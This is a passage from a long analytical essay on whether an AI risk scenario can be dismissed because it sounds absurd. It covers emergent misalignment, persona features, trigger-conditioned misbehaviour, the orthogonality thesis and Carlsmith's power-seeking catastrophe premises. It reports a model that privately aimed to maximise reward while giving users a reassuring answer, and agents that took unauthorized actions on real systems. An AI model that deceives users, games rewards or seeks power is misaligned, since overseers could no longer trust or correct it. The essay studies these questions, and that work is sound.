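Emergent misalignment is one result, and an unusually famous one. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts on a larger set of questions. Each question asked which of two competing methods from published papers had done better on a set of standard tests. Twenty-five experts in language processing judged 45 pairs of methods, with five experts on each pair. They spent about nine minutes on each judgement, and most had published on the topic.

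The majority verdict was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic in hindsight raised this to 60%. A language model that Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier comparisons got 64.4%, while general-purpose models without this training did about as well as chance.

The experts agreed with the majority verdict on their pair 75% of the time. Each expert's own vote counted toward that majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The experts apparently shared few impressions about these pairs, and the ones they did share didn't help. Wen and colleagues also found that experts were often misled when the less effective method involved more complicated mathematics.

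With only 45 pairs, these results are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 63%. The pairs were also difficult. The fine-tuned model scored 77% on the full collection of 1,585, so the experts might have done better there too.

The task also differs from recognising an absurd claim. Both methods in each pair were sensible enough for somebody to publish, so the experts were choosing between two plausible options. Their poor results are a reason to doubt fine judgements about which technique will work, but much weaker evidence about whether experts can spot a hopeless idea.

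Prediction is hard in other sciences as well. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of experiments in the natural sciences and found that experts were right about 20% of the time and leading AI models between 14% and 26%. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Wen's experts, who had only two answers to choose from. But *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that both models and experts were more often right when they were confident. Confidence can therefore be evidence of accuracy in some fields, but nobody has shown that this holds for the feeling that a claim about an artificial agent is absurd.

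### Whether language models are human enough for intuition to work

Even if all of this is true of towers and Go, language models may be a special case. In their first and longest stage of training, they learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all written by people. To do that well, a model has to represent how people of many kinds write, argue and behave. Further training selects one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to. If a model's behaviour comes from what it has learned about human characters, expectations based on people could fit it much better than they fit a falling tower.

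The leading explanation of emergent misalignment supports this reply. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to write such code. One way to do that is to change the assistant's general character, since a malicious assistant would be more likely to slip a flaw into a novice's program. Evans points out that an assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise honest and kind would have a very strange personality, one that human writing hardly ever depicts. Training may therefore make the assistant malicious in general, since that character is more familiar from human writing.

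Researchers have found signs of this inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identifies a pattern of internal activity labelled a "toxic persona". In the original training text, this pattern was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned more effectively than strengthening any other pattern examined. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four other models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single pattern made as many as 62% of answers misaligned, and weakening such patterns nearly restored normal behaviour in misaligned models. The team searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

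Intentions also seem to matter, as they would with a person. In one version of the original experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code still had flaws, but most of the misalignment disappeared. The model's behaviour fits the distinction between writing faulty code maliciously and writing it for students to study.

In another experiment, Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life. No single fact identified anybody, but together they matched Hitler. The model then gave Hitler's name as its own and expressed his political views, which were not in the training data. Fine-tuning on about 200 examples that used bird names common in the nineteenth century had a similar effect. Some models described the telegraph as a recent invention and expressed outdated opinions about women.

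All this makes sense to a reader of novels, but nearly all the explanations came after the results. The researchers who answered the survey also knew how villains behave in stories, and they still didn't expect the result. People who had long thought of language models as simulating characters may have been less surprised, but without a forecast made at the time, there is little evidence that they were. Evans's team did use the idea of a persona to design the Hitler experiment, and the expected effect appeared. That is better evidence than an explanation fitted to a known result, although Evans says the team adjusted the set-up somewhat to get it to work.

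If the persona explanation is right, imagining what one would do oneself is a poor way to predict how a model that has taken on a villain's character will behave, and knowing how people write villains may be a better one. Even films about rogue machines may be of some use, since a model trained partly on such stories may sometimes reproduce them.

Other results don't fit human expectations at all. In one experiment, Evans's team gave a model a fondness for owls and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They removed any sequences that might be associated with owls, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model also came to prefer owls, choosing them about 60% of the time. This worked well only when both models came from the same original one, so the numbers probably didn't contain a hidden message that any good reader could find. The same transfer occurred in tiny networks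 that recognise handwriting, which have never learned about human personalities. Evans remarks that a person who developed a passion for owls would not continue number sequences any differently.

His team got another strange result when they trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave ordinary advice, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A person could give the same bad advice, but people's characters don't usually change when someone mentions the sea.

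Even the original misaligned models were inconsistent. The same model might invite Nazis to dinner in one answer and Gandhi and Martin Luther King in the next. A person who did this would seem to be either joking or hiding something. Evans thinks the training leaves a mixture of the helpful character and several bad ones, with different ones appearing at different times.

AI systems' abilities don't go together the way people's do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes leading systems as "jagged". Some had reached the gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from simple errors in a long task, which nobody would expect of a human mathematician. Newer models may have fewer such gaps, but the pattern shows that an AI system's success at one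 task is weaker evidence of success at another than a person's would be.

These cases suggest that human-based expectations work fairly well for predicting what a language model will say once someone knows which character it has adopted. They work badly for predicting what will cause a change of character, or how a preference will pass from one model to another. Emergent misalignment involved a change of character, so it makes sense that researchers failed to predict it but found it easy to explain afterward.

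It is also unclear how far the human likeness would extend to more capable systems. Evans guesses that current models have little ability to pursue aims except through some such character, but he treats this as an open question. He also notes that human writing contains few examples of the AI systems companies now want to build. Most of the artificial agents it describes are much weaker models or science fiction. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, the model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to maximize reward, then gave the user a more reassuring answer. People also hide their goals, but this goal is closer to a paperclip maximizer's than to most people's. The model's statement might not describe what was driving its behavior, however.

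### Why surprising results are a biased sample

In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had taken unauthorized actions on real systems, but we can't tell from incident reports how often people's expectations about agents are wrong.

Researchers, editors and journalists all prefer surprises. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose what *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. Researchers had little reason to submit a story about a simulated creature that walked as intended.

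Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments and correctly predict the results of 950. If they publish 80% of the surprising results and 10% of the expected ones, readers will see 40 surprises and 95 expected results. Intuition will appear to fail about 30% of the time, when its real failure rate is 5%. If newspapers report only the surprises, their readers will see only the cases where intuition failed.

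Publication bias matters less for claims that something can never happen. One well-checked case of a narrow bad habit spreading to a model's other behaviour refutes the claim that it can't spread, however many experiments with unsurprising results went unpublished. Those unpublished experiments do matter when judging how much weight to give the next impression that a claim is absurd.

### What a fair error rate would require

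A fair test would begin with a list of claims about what particular systems will do, some ordinary-sounding and some absurd-sounding. The list would be written before anyone knew the answers. Judges would record their impression of each claim and the probability they gave it. Researchers would then run every experiment on the list, publish all the results, including the uninteresting ones, and calculate the likelihood ratio from the counts.

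The survey on emergent misalignment came fairly close to this because it mixed the real results with other possible ones. If researchers had also run the experiments for those other results and published all the ratings, they could have calculated how much evidence the respondents' surprise provided.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a machine-learning paper, shows that keeping complete records is practical. It lists all 213 forecasts that its researchers registered for 18 runs and their follow-ups, with the odds for each. Of these, 110 came true, 75 did not, and 28 could not be scored, usually because the relevant part of the experiment never ran. The paper also marks the forecasts added after a run had started.

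About 59% of the scored forecasts came true. The other 41% aren't necessarily errors, because the table counts a forecast as a miss whenever the event didn't happen, even if the forecaster had given it only a 40% chance. Finding the error rate requires comparing the odds with the results, for example by checking whether forecasts at 70% came true about 70% of the time. These were also mostly forecasts of scores, made by people who knew the system well, so they don't test first impressions of strange claims.

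Strict scoring can make a nearly correct forecast look as bad as a foolish one. One entry in the table gave an 80% chance that a score would fall between 70 and 80, and it missed because the score was 69.29. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, instead measures how far a predicted score is from the real one and divides this by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. A one-point error then counts for little where scores usually change by ten points. Questions such as whether a model is misaligned have no such scale, so the judges and experimenters would have to agree on the scoring method before anyone saw the answers.

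A stronger conclusion requires more claims. Suppose 90% of false claims sound absurd to a group of judges, and none of the true claims they have checked did. The table shows the strongest likelihood ratio this record could support with 95% confidence.

| True claims checked, none of which had sounded absurd | Highest rate of absurd-sounding true claims consistent with the record | Likelihood ratio supported |
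|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 1/9 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 1/30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 1/90 |
| 830 | 0.36% | About 1/250 |

A few dozen true claims would be enough to show that sounding absurd counts somewhat against a claim. Dismissing a claim outright because it sounds absurd requires a likelihood ratio of about 1/250, and establishing that ratio would take about 830 true claims, none of which had sounded absurd. No published study of artificial optimizers has a sample anywhere near that large.

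Researchers would also need separate figures for different kinds of system. If they averaged over evolved programs, Go players and language models, they could miss that people judge one kind well and another badly, just as the average for the three science-fiction writers hid Heinlein's poor record with surprising predictions. They would also need to update the figures for language models regularly. Evans recalls that when his team fine-tuned models on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers was around 20% for GPT-4o and perhaps 60% for GPT-4.1, so expectations based on GPT-4o would already have been out of date.

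## The objection that an intelligent agent would not pursue a foolish goal

Many people who find the paperclip maximizer absurd see a contradiction in its description, rather than generalising from experience with machines. They think anything clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that paperclips don't matter. Armstrong defends the opposite view at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He introduced the forum version as an argument against the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI system would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He said the paper would succeed if it made people argue for that belief instead of assuming it.

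The belief that an intelligent agent would not pursue a foolish goal may come partly from how people judge each other. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite a 2018 study by Stellar and Willer in which participants rated people who had behaved immorally as less competent, even though they said that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. If people judge machines the same way, a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips would probably seem unintelligent to them. The belief could still be true, and several philosophers and AI researchers have argued for it.

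### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom sees no contradiction in an intelligent agent pursuing a foolish goal. His orthogonality thesis treats how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants as independent of each other, so an agent of more or less any ability could have more or less any final goal. On this view, one superintelligence could be devoted to maximizing paperclips and another, equally intelligent, to curing diseases.

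Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at finding means to whatever end one has. Some philosophers use "rationality" in a broader sense that includes wanting sensible things. Bostrom chose the narrower idea because it is more useful for predicting what a system will do, and a system that fails some philosophical standard of reasonableness could still be very powerful.

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, and adds another exception for goals so complex that writing one down would take five planets' worth of material. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal of manageable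 complexity that doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The goal of making paperclips meets both conditions.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. A man who believes his house is on fire will run outside only if he wants to live, or wants something else that burning would prevent. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every truth without acquiring a new final goal.

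Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory of motivation, and Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. It might become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or engineers might build an optimizing process so alien that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires. Bostrom doesn't prove that any of these is possible, but a critic who rejects the thesis because Hume was wrong has to rule out all three.

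### Understanding what the makers meant

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked stories in which a machine follows its instructions to a disastrous end. In one, people tell a superintelligence to maximize human happiness, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore found it odd that a machine supposedly too clever for anyone to stop would also believe that kindness might require doing something violently against people's will. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the same plan.

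He was continuing an older dispute. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learned from photographs to recognise smiling faces, used them as its measure of success, and eventually filled the galaxy with microscopic smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that the example assumed a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

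Hibbard's objection confuses knowing what people want with wanting it too. Yudkowsky's machine could tell human faces from smileys. But it chooses its actions by its face-recogniser's score, and if smileys get the highest score, the machine has no reason to act on the difference. Similarly, a clever tax adviser may know exactly what the legislators meant by a law and use that knowledge to guess which loopholes they overlooked.

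Loosemore thought the stories depended on what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that a machine never doubts its conclusions. In his view, a real superintelligence would know that its concepts were vague, its probabilities unreliable and its programmers capable of mistakes. He argued that if the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan conflicts with their intentions and must come from a design error, the story works only if the machine replies "I don't care". No machine aware of its own fallibility, he argued, could coherently give that reply. He denied that he was expecting the machine to have human values, since his argument required only logical consistency.

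Whether the reply is inconsistent depends on what the machine might be wrong about. If the programmers point out that the drip will kill half the patients, the machine learns that its plan will achieve less of its own goal, and a machine that knows it makes mistakes should listen. If they point out only that they meant something else, it learns what they intended. It can agree that they made an error without contradicting itself, and it has a reason to change course only if doing what they meant is among its goals.

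Yudkowsky warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with its programmers first would do this without checking. The answer depends on how the engineers write the instruction. A rule against acting without permission forbids the rewiring, but a score for how satisfied the programmers end up rewards it. Loosemore also expected that working AI systems would balance many weak constraints at once, as he thought brains do, rather than follow a single explicit formula. That would make such scenarios unlikely, but he had called them logically incoherent, which is a much stronger claim.

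### What language models show about knowing and caring

Loosemore was right that capable systems would understand people well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and so are much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. It mentions a well-known failure in which a simple game-playing program learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. It points out that any current language model could explain why collecting the keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

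*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. They learn from human writing, which combines facts and values, and their training favours answers that are both correct and acceptable to users. The paper also argues that such a model chooses intermediate steps because they seem plausible, not just because they could in principle lead to a goal. It concludes that this lets language models avoid the paperclip scenario.

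If knowledge and values were inseparable in language models, changing one should badly damage the other. Research on emergent misalignment partly tests this. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code shifted what it appeared to favour while leaving nearly all of its knowledge in place. Most of its answers were still harmless, though, so the training didn't replace one set of values with another.

Myers and Everett accept that more capable models now tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. They note that a capable model that never had this training, or had it removed by fine-tuning, doesn't show the same agreement. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) adds that models have become much more capable in three years, yet still flatter users and give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. If understanding were enough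 to make a model behave well, these faults should have been fading as the models improved.

A model that explains why it would be wrong to hoard keys shows that it knows what people want. Asking it more ethical questions mostly tests the same knowledge. Its behaviour is better evidence of what it cares about, but only in situations where a model that cares would act differently from one that doesn't. Suppose a model that cares about people's wishes behaves well in 99% of tests, and one that merely knows what the testers are looking for behaves well in 90%. A pass then favours caring by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Further tests of the same kind add little, because the knowledge that let the model pass one will usually let it pass the rest.

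### Reflecting on the goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, meaning skill at finding means to an end. They object that people who fear a superintelligence also use the word in a broader sense. These people rely on the narrow sense when they argue that a superintelligence could have any goal, but picture a mind like ours with much greater abilities when they argue that it would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two don't combine into a valid argument.

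Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. But today's Go programs consider none of this. Once a machine can think beyond the game to its power supply, Müller and Cannon ask, what would stop it from questioning its goal too? An adult playing chess with a child can decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. They think any line between thinking about how to win and thinking about whether winning matters is arbitrary.

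*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) argues that an agent needs a standard to judge whether one goal is better than another, and that its current goal is that standard. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to. Keeping its current goal will nearly always lead to more, so it can reflect thoroughly on that goal and still keep it.

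On this account, the Go machine cares about its power supply because it would lose games without power, but by its own standard nothing is more important than Go. Häggström says that greater intelligence would make the machine *less* likely to accept that some things are more important, just as it would make the machine less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. The machine could understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, but Häggström imagines it reacting with "Yes, but so what".

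He does describe a case in which a paperclip maximizer would change its goal. A more powerful AI system threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip in reach, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful system offers to create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

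However, people often revise their goals without any such bargain. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung offers two explanations of why a superintelligence might differ. The first is that people's only final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. This seems weak, since it implies that nobody values friendship or music for its own sake. The second, better explanation is that engineers often set an AI system's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, whereas people's goals may not form separately from their reasoning.

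Häggström suggests that people are flexible because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, and he allows that they may not have any. That concession helps Müller and Cannon, because if an artificial agent's goals were as unsettled as a person's, reflection might change them too. Häggström also admits that his defence is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow goal, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had that goal. That answer follows from what he means by a final goal, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent machine could have a stable one.

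Müller and Cannon have good grounds for saying that some intelligent agents would revise a foolish goal. But to refute the thesis when intelligence is understood in their broader sense, they would need to show that every agent with that kind of intelligence would revise such a goal, and the human examples can't show that.

### Discovering what is worth doing

A moral realist can offer the standard that Häggström thinks is missing by holding that some things are worth pursuing whether or not anybody wants them. On this view, a superintelligence would discover truths about value much as it would discover truths of mathematics, which nobody can observe either. It would see that happiness is worth pursuing and that paperclips aren't, and change its goal. The idea is old. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the view that more rational beings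 have better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher who defended objective reasons, described a man whose goal seems plainly irrational. The man cares about future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. A realist about objective reasons may conclude that a sufficiently intelligent agent would drop such a quirk, and would drop a passion for paperclips for the same reason.

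Parfit's man has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will hurt just as much on Tuesday and that the names of days are conventions, so giving him more information wouldn't change his preference. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. His orthogonality thesis requires only that someone like him could be excellent at prediction and planning.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for three claims that the realist needs: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of philosophers specialising in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that moral judgements bring motivation with them. If the two views were independent,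 about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real share is probably lower. A survey can't establish whether the three claims are true, but many realists evidently reject one that this argument depends on.

Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't rule out a paperclip maximizer even if it were true. Suppose a professor of ethics publishes excellent papers and gives wise advice, but is completely unmoved by any of it. A strict internalist would say that she isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, perhaps because she uses the word "wrong" without fully meaning it, but he wouldn't deny that she could exist. Likewise, if a superintelligence called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, he would say that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, but this wouldn't make such a superintelligence impossible.

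The realist therefore needs the stronger principle that understanding what is right moves any agent to do it. Yudkowsky agrees in *Orthogonality Thesis* that this principle contradicts the thesis. A defender of the principle might say that a paperclip maximizer could never *truly* understand morality. Yudkowsky replies that it might still predict with extreme accuracy what people would say about right and wrong. The defender then has to show that the missing understanding would also make the machine worse at practical tasks such as science or planning.

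Peter Railton has argued for something similar. According to Dung, Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other, and cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, systems that learn much as people do will tend to acquire decent values along with their abilities, though he doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral.

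Dung finds some evidence against this objection in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward that its engineers have defined. The engineers can choose more or less any reward that isn't too rare and train the program to become very good at getting it. Some programs trained to play video games have learned to circle forever collecting points, which nobody intended. These programs are skilled at something pointless, but their skills are narrow. Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could teach a system to handle the whole range of real-world problems.

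Someone who takes the Tall Order seriously should give it some weight when estimating the probability that a superintelligence, once built, would have a goal that is terrible for people. If they would otherwise put that probability at 30%, and they give the Tall Order a 20% probability, the 30% falls to 24%, provided the true morality rules out all such goals. But it might not. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered what would follow if, objectively, only pleasure mattered. A superintelligence might then have strong moral reasons to convert human brains, along with everything else, into matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Most people would probably find that about as absurd as the paperclips.

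### Whether being able to imagine an agent shows that it is possible

Supporters of the thesis sometimes rely on intuition too. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence whose sole fundamental goal is to count grains of sand. Anyone who thinks it is risky to reject an agent because it sounds absurd should also be wary of accepting one because it is easy to picture.

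In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no computer program can examine every other program and correctly report whether it will ever stop running. People can easily imagine such a program because they leave out how it would work. Similarly, people who imagine a paperclip maximizer usually picture a factory and wire but leave out how the agent would reason.

Imagination may still provide some evidence. If being able to imagine an agent is evidence that it is possible, being unable to imagine it must be evidence that it is not. Suppose people can imagine 60% of the possible agents they hear described and 40% of the impossible ones. Being able to imagine an agent then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40 in favour of its being possible, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%. Being unable to imagine it has a ratio of 40/60, which lowers a probability of 50% to 40%.

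Success and failure in imagining an agent don't have to be equally strong evidence about whether it is possible. If people can imagine 90% of possible agents and 60% of impossible ones, success raises the probability that an agent is possible from 50% to 60%, but failure lowers it to 20%. So a supporter who cites how easily he can imagine the paperclip maximizer can't dismiss a sceptic's failure to imagine it as worthless evidence. He could try to show that she failed only because making paperclips would bore her, and she could ask whether he imagined anything beyond the factory.

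Yudkowsky has a better argument, which people have to reason through rather than just picture. Suppose aliens credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip humans made. People would have no special difficulty finding ways to make a lot of paperclips. They would also remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it helped. Since people could manage this planning, Yudkowsky concludes that there could be an agent that does the same planning because it wants paperclips.

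In Yudkowsky's story, an alien offers to pay people for making paperclips, and they have no special difficulty working out how to make them. A sceptic will question the step from these people to an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, because the people want the money. Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that some possible agent pursues paperclips, from a strong form, that such an agent needn't be inefficient, twisted or unable to think about itself. The story makes it hard to argue that planning is the obstacle, so a sceptic has to name another, perhaps that an agent couldn't keep the goal once it thought hard about it.

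Armstrong also tries to put the burden of proof on the sceptic. Anyone who denies that a capable agent could have a certain goal must hold, for example, that a human society given a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would fail to design such an agent. Armstrong says that such claims seem "extraordinarily strong". They do seem so, but this is a judgement about how a claim sounds, and a philosopher who believes that intelligence leads to good values may not share it.

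Arguments from mathematical constructions depend less on how plausible a claim sounds. AIXI is a formula for an ideal agent that chooses the actions leading to the most reward, and it works the same way for any reward. No computer could run AIXI, and the versions that a computer could run in principle need enormous resources. Yudkowsky adds that one of these versions can only have goals about its own inputs. An engineer could reward it for a high reading on a paperclip counter, but it might then tamper with the counter and make no paperclips.

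Yudkowsky says that other formulas describe agents that would pursue any given goal in the outside world, if they had more computing power than their whole environment contains. These formulas are counterexamples to the claim that *every* possible mind must reject a foolish goal. But the simplest of them describe agents that can't modify themselves, so those alone don't rebut Müller and Cannon's view that the ability to reflect on one's goals makes the difference.

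### Possible goals and likely goals

A person can accept the orthogonality thesis and still be confident that nobody will ever meet a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one liked. Armstrong thinks it matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The name can mislead, because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". Myers and Everett point out that the thesis is compatible with intelligence and good values going together in practice.

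Suppose a stationery company wants an AI system to run its factory, and an engineer there calls the paperclip story absurd. She expects the company to take a language model trained on human writing and train it further on the decisions of managers who stop production when the warehouse is full. She also expects somebody to switch the system off the first time it orders a million tonnes of steel. If she is right, and the chance that this system becomes a paperclip maximizer is less than one in a billion, her intuition is an excellent forecast. But the thesis is only that such an agent could exist, and her knowledge of the factory has no bearing on that. Citing the thesis against her would be equally mistaken, because she never said such an agent was impossible.

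Her forecast is also about only one goal. Suppose a training method could leave a system with any one of 1,000 goals that nobody intended, each with a probability of 0.01%. Someone who calls each goal far-fetched would be right every time, yet the chance that the system ends up with one of them is 10%. To find out whether the real total is closer to 10% or zero, people have to study how training shapes goals.

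Writers disagree about which goals intelligent agents are likely to have. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI system with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Language models have made this less convincing, because they pick up many human attitudes from text without anyone having to program them in. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, accepts that strange goals are logically possible but argues that competition would eliminate most of them. It predicts that among agents that improve themselves and compete, those whose goals directly favour greater intelligence and more options would be the most successful, outcompeting agents that pursue human morality or paperclips. This argument assumes many competing agents, since a single system with no rivals would face no such pressure.

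Häggström, building on a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves whenever the agent revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but always ends up in the same place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. Häggström suggests that there might instead be a limited number of resting places, each drawing in the goals around it. Designers would then need to learn where these places are and give the agent a starting goal that leads to the right one. Nobody has identified them, and people's sense of which goals could last comes almost entirely from watching other people settle on theirs.

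## The objection that AI catastrophe as a whole sounds absurd

A machine with a terrible goal would cause a catastrophe only if somebody built it, put it to use and failed to stop it. People who accept that such a machine is possible may still find it ridiculous that all three would happen.

### The argument in six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the AI catastrophe scenario into six premises and gave each a probability. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. These systems also make plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to include what they would gain from power over people.

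In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events over short periods, to estimate the probability of the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports their answers. In both columns, the probability of each premise is conditional on the ones above it being true.

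| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
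| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | About 5% | 1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He had never treated the 5% as precise, and said his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

The superforecasters' six answers multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. Medians needn't multiply out exactly, but some critics, including Nate Soares, think long lists of premises produce numbers that are too low. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, and they find it hard to imagine already knowing that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith answers that a short list can hide how many things have to go wrong.

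Only part of this argument is about an unfamiliar agent. Premise 3 is mostly about how training shapes a system's goals, and premises 4 and 5 depend partly on what the systems would try to do and how good they would be at it. The argument also requires companies to find the systems profitable and release them too early, and governments to respond badly to the first accidents. People have plenty of experience judging companies and governments, whose record is mixed. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and that people have chosen not to clone human beings, but the world's response to climate change made him pessimistic about international cooperation. Premise 6 is a value judgement, so experience of how systems or institutions behave does not settle it.

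The superforecasters thought the unfamiliar agent was more likely than Carlsmith did: multiplying the first three premises gives 42% on their figures and 21% on his. But they thought the rest of his argument was far less likely. If the first three premises are true, the other three have a combined probability of 0.5% on their figures and 25% on his. The widest gap is over whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

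Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and the world recovers from disasters of that size. That experience is a good reason to doubt that a given disaster will end civilization. It is a weaker reason if the cause of the disaster adapts to the response. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, he writes.

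### Doomsday movements and clever arguments

Some critics think people should reject the case for AI catastrophe before weighing its premises. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You question them for an hour and can't fault their case. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience suggests that they are a cult. Judging the visitors by their arguments is the inside view, and judging them by what such people are usually like is the outside view.

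Cegłowski thought the movement worried about AI looked much like a religion, with an all-powerful being that would either save people or destroy them, a sense of urgency, and a constant need for money. He counted four ways its members expected to become immortal.

He also had reason to distrust his own reaction to a good argument. In his twenties, he used to drive home at night through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He found that Scott Alexander had described the same weakness. As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by cranks and believed each one until he read the rebuttal, which he then believed instead. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement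 of them.

Suppose a listener is convinced by 90% of the true strange claims that clever people defend to him, and by 60% of the false ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If he gave the visitors in robes a 1% chance of being right before they spoke, he should give them about 1.5% after an hour of arguments he can't refute.

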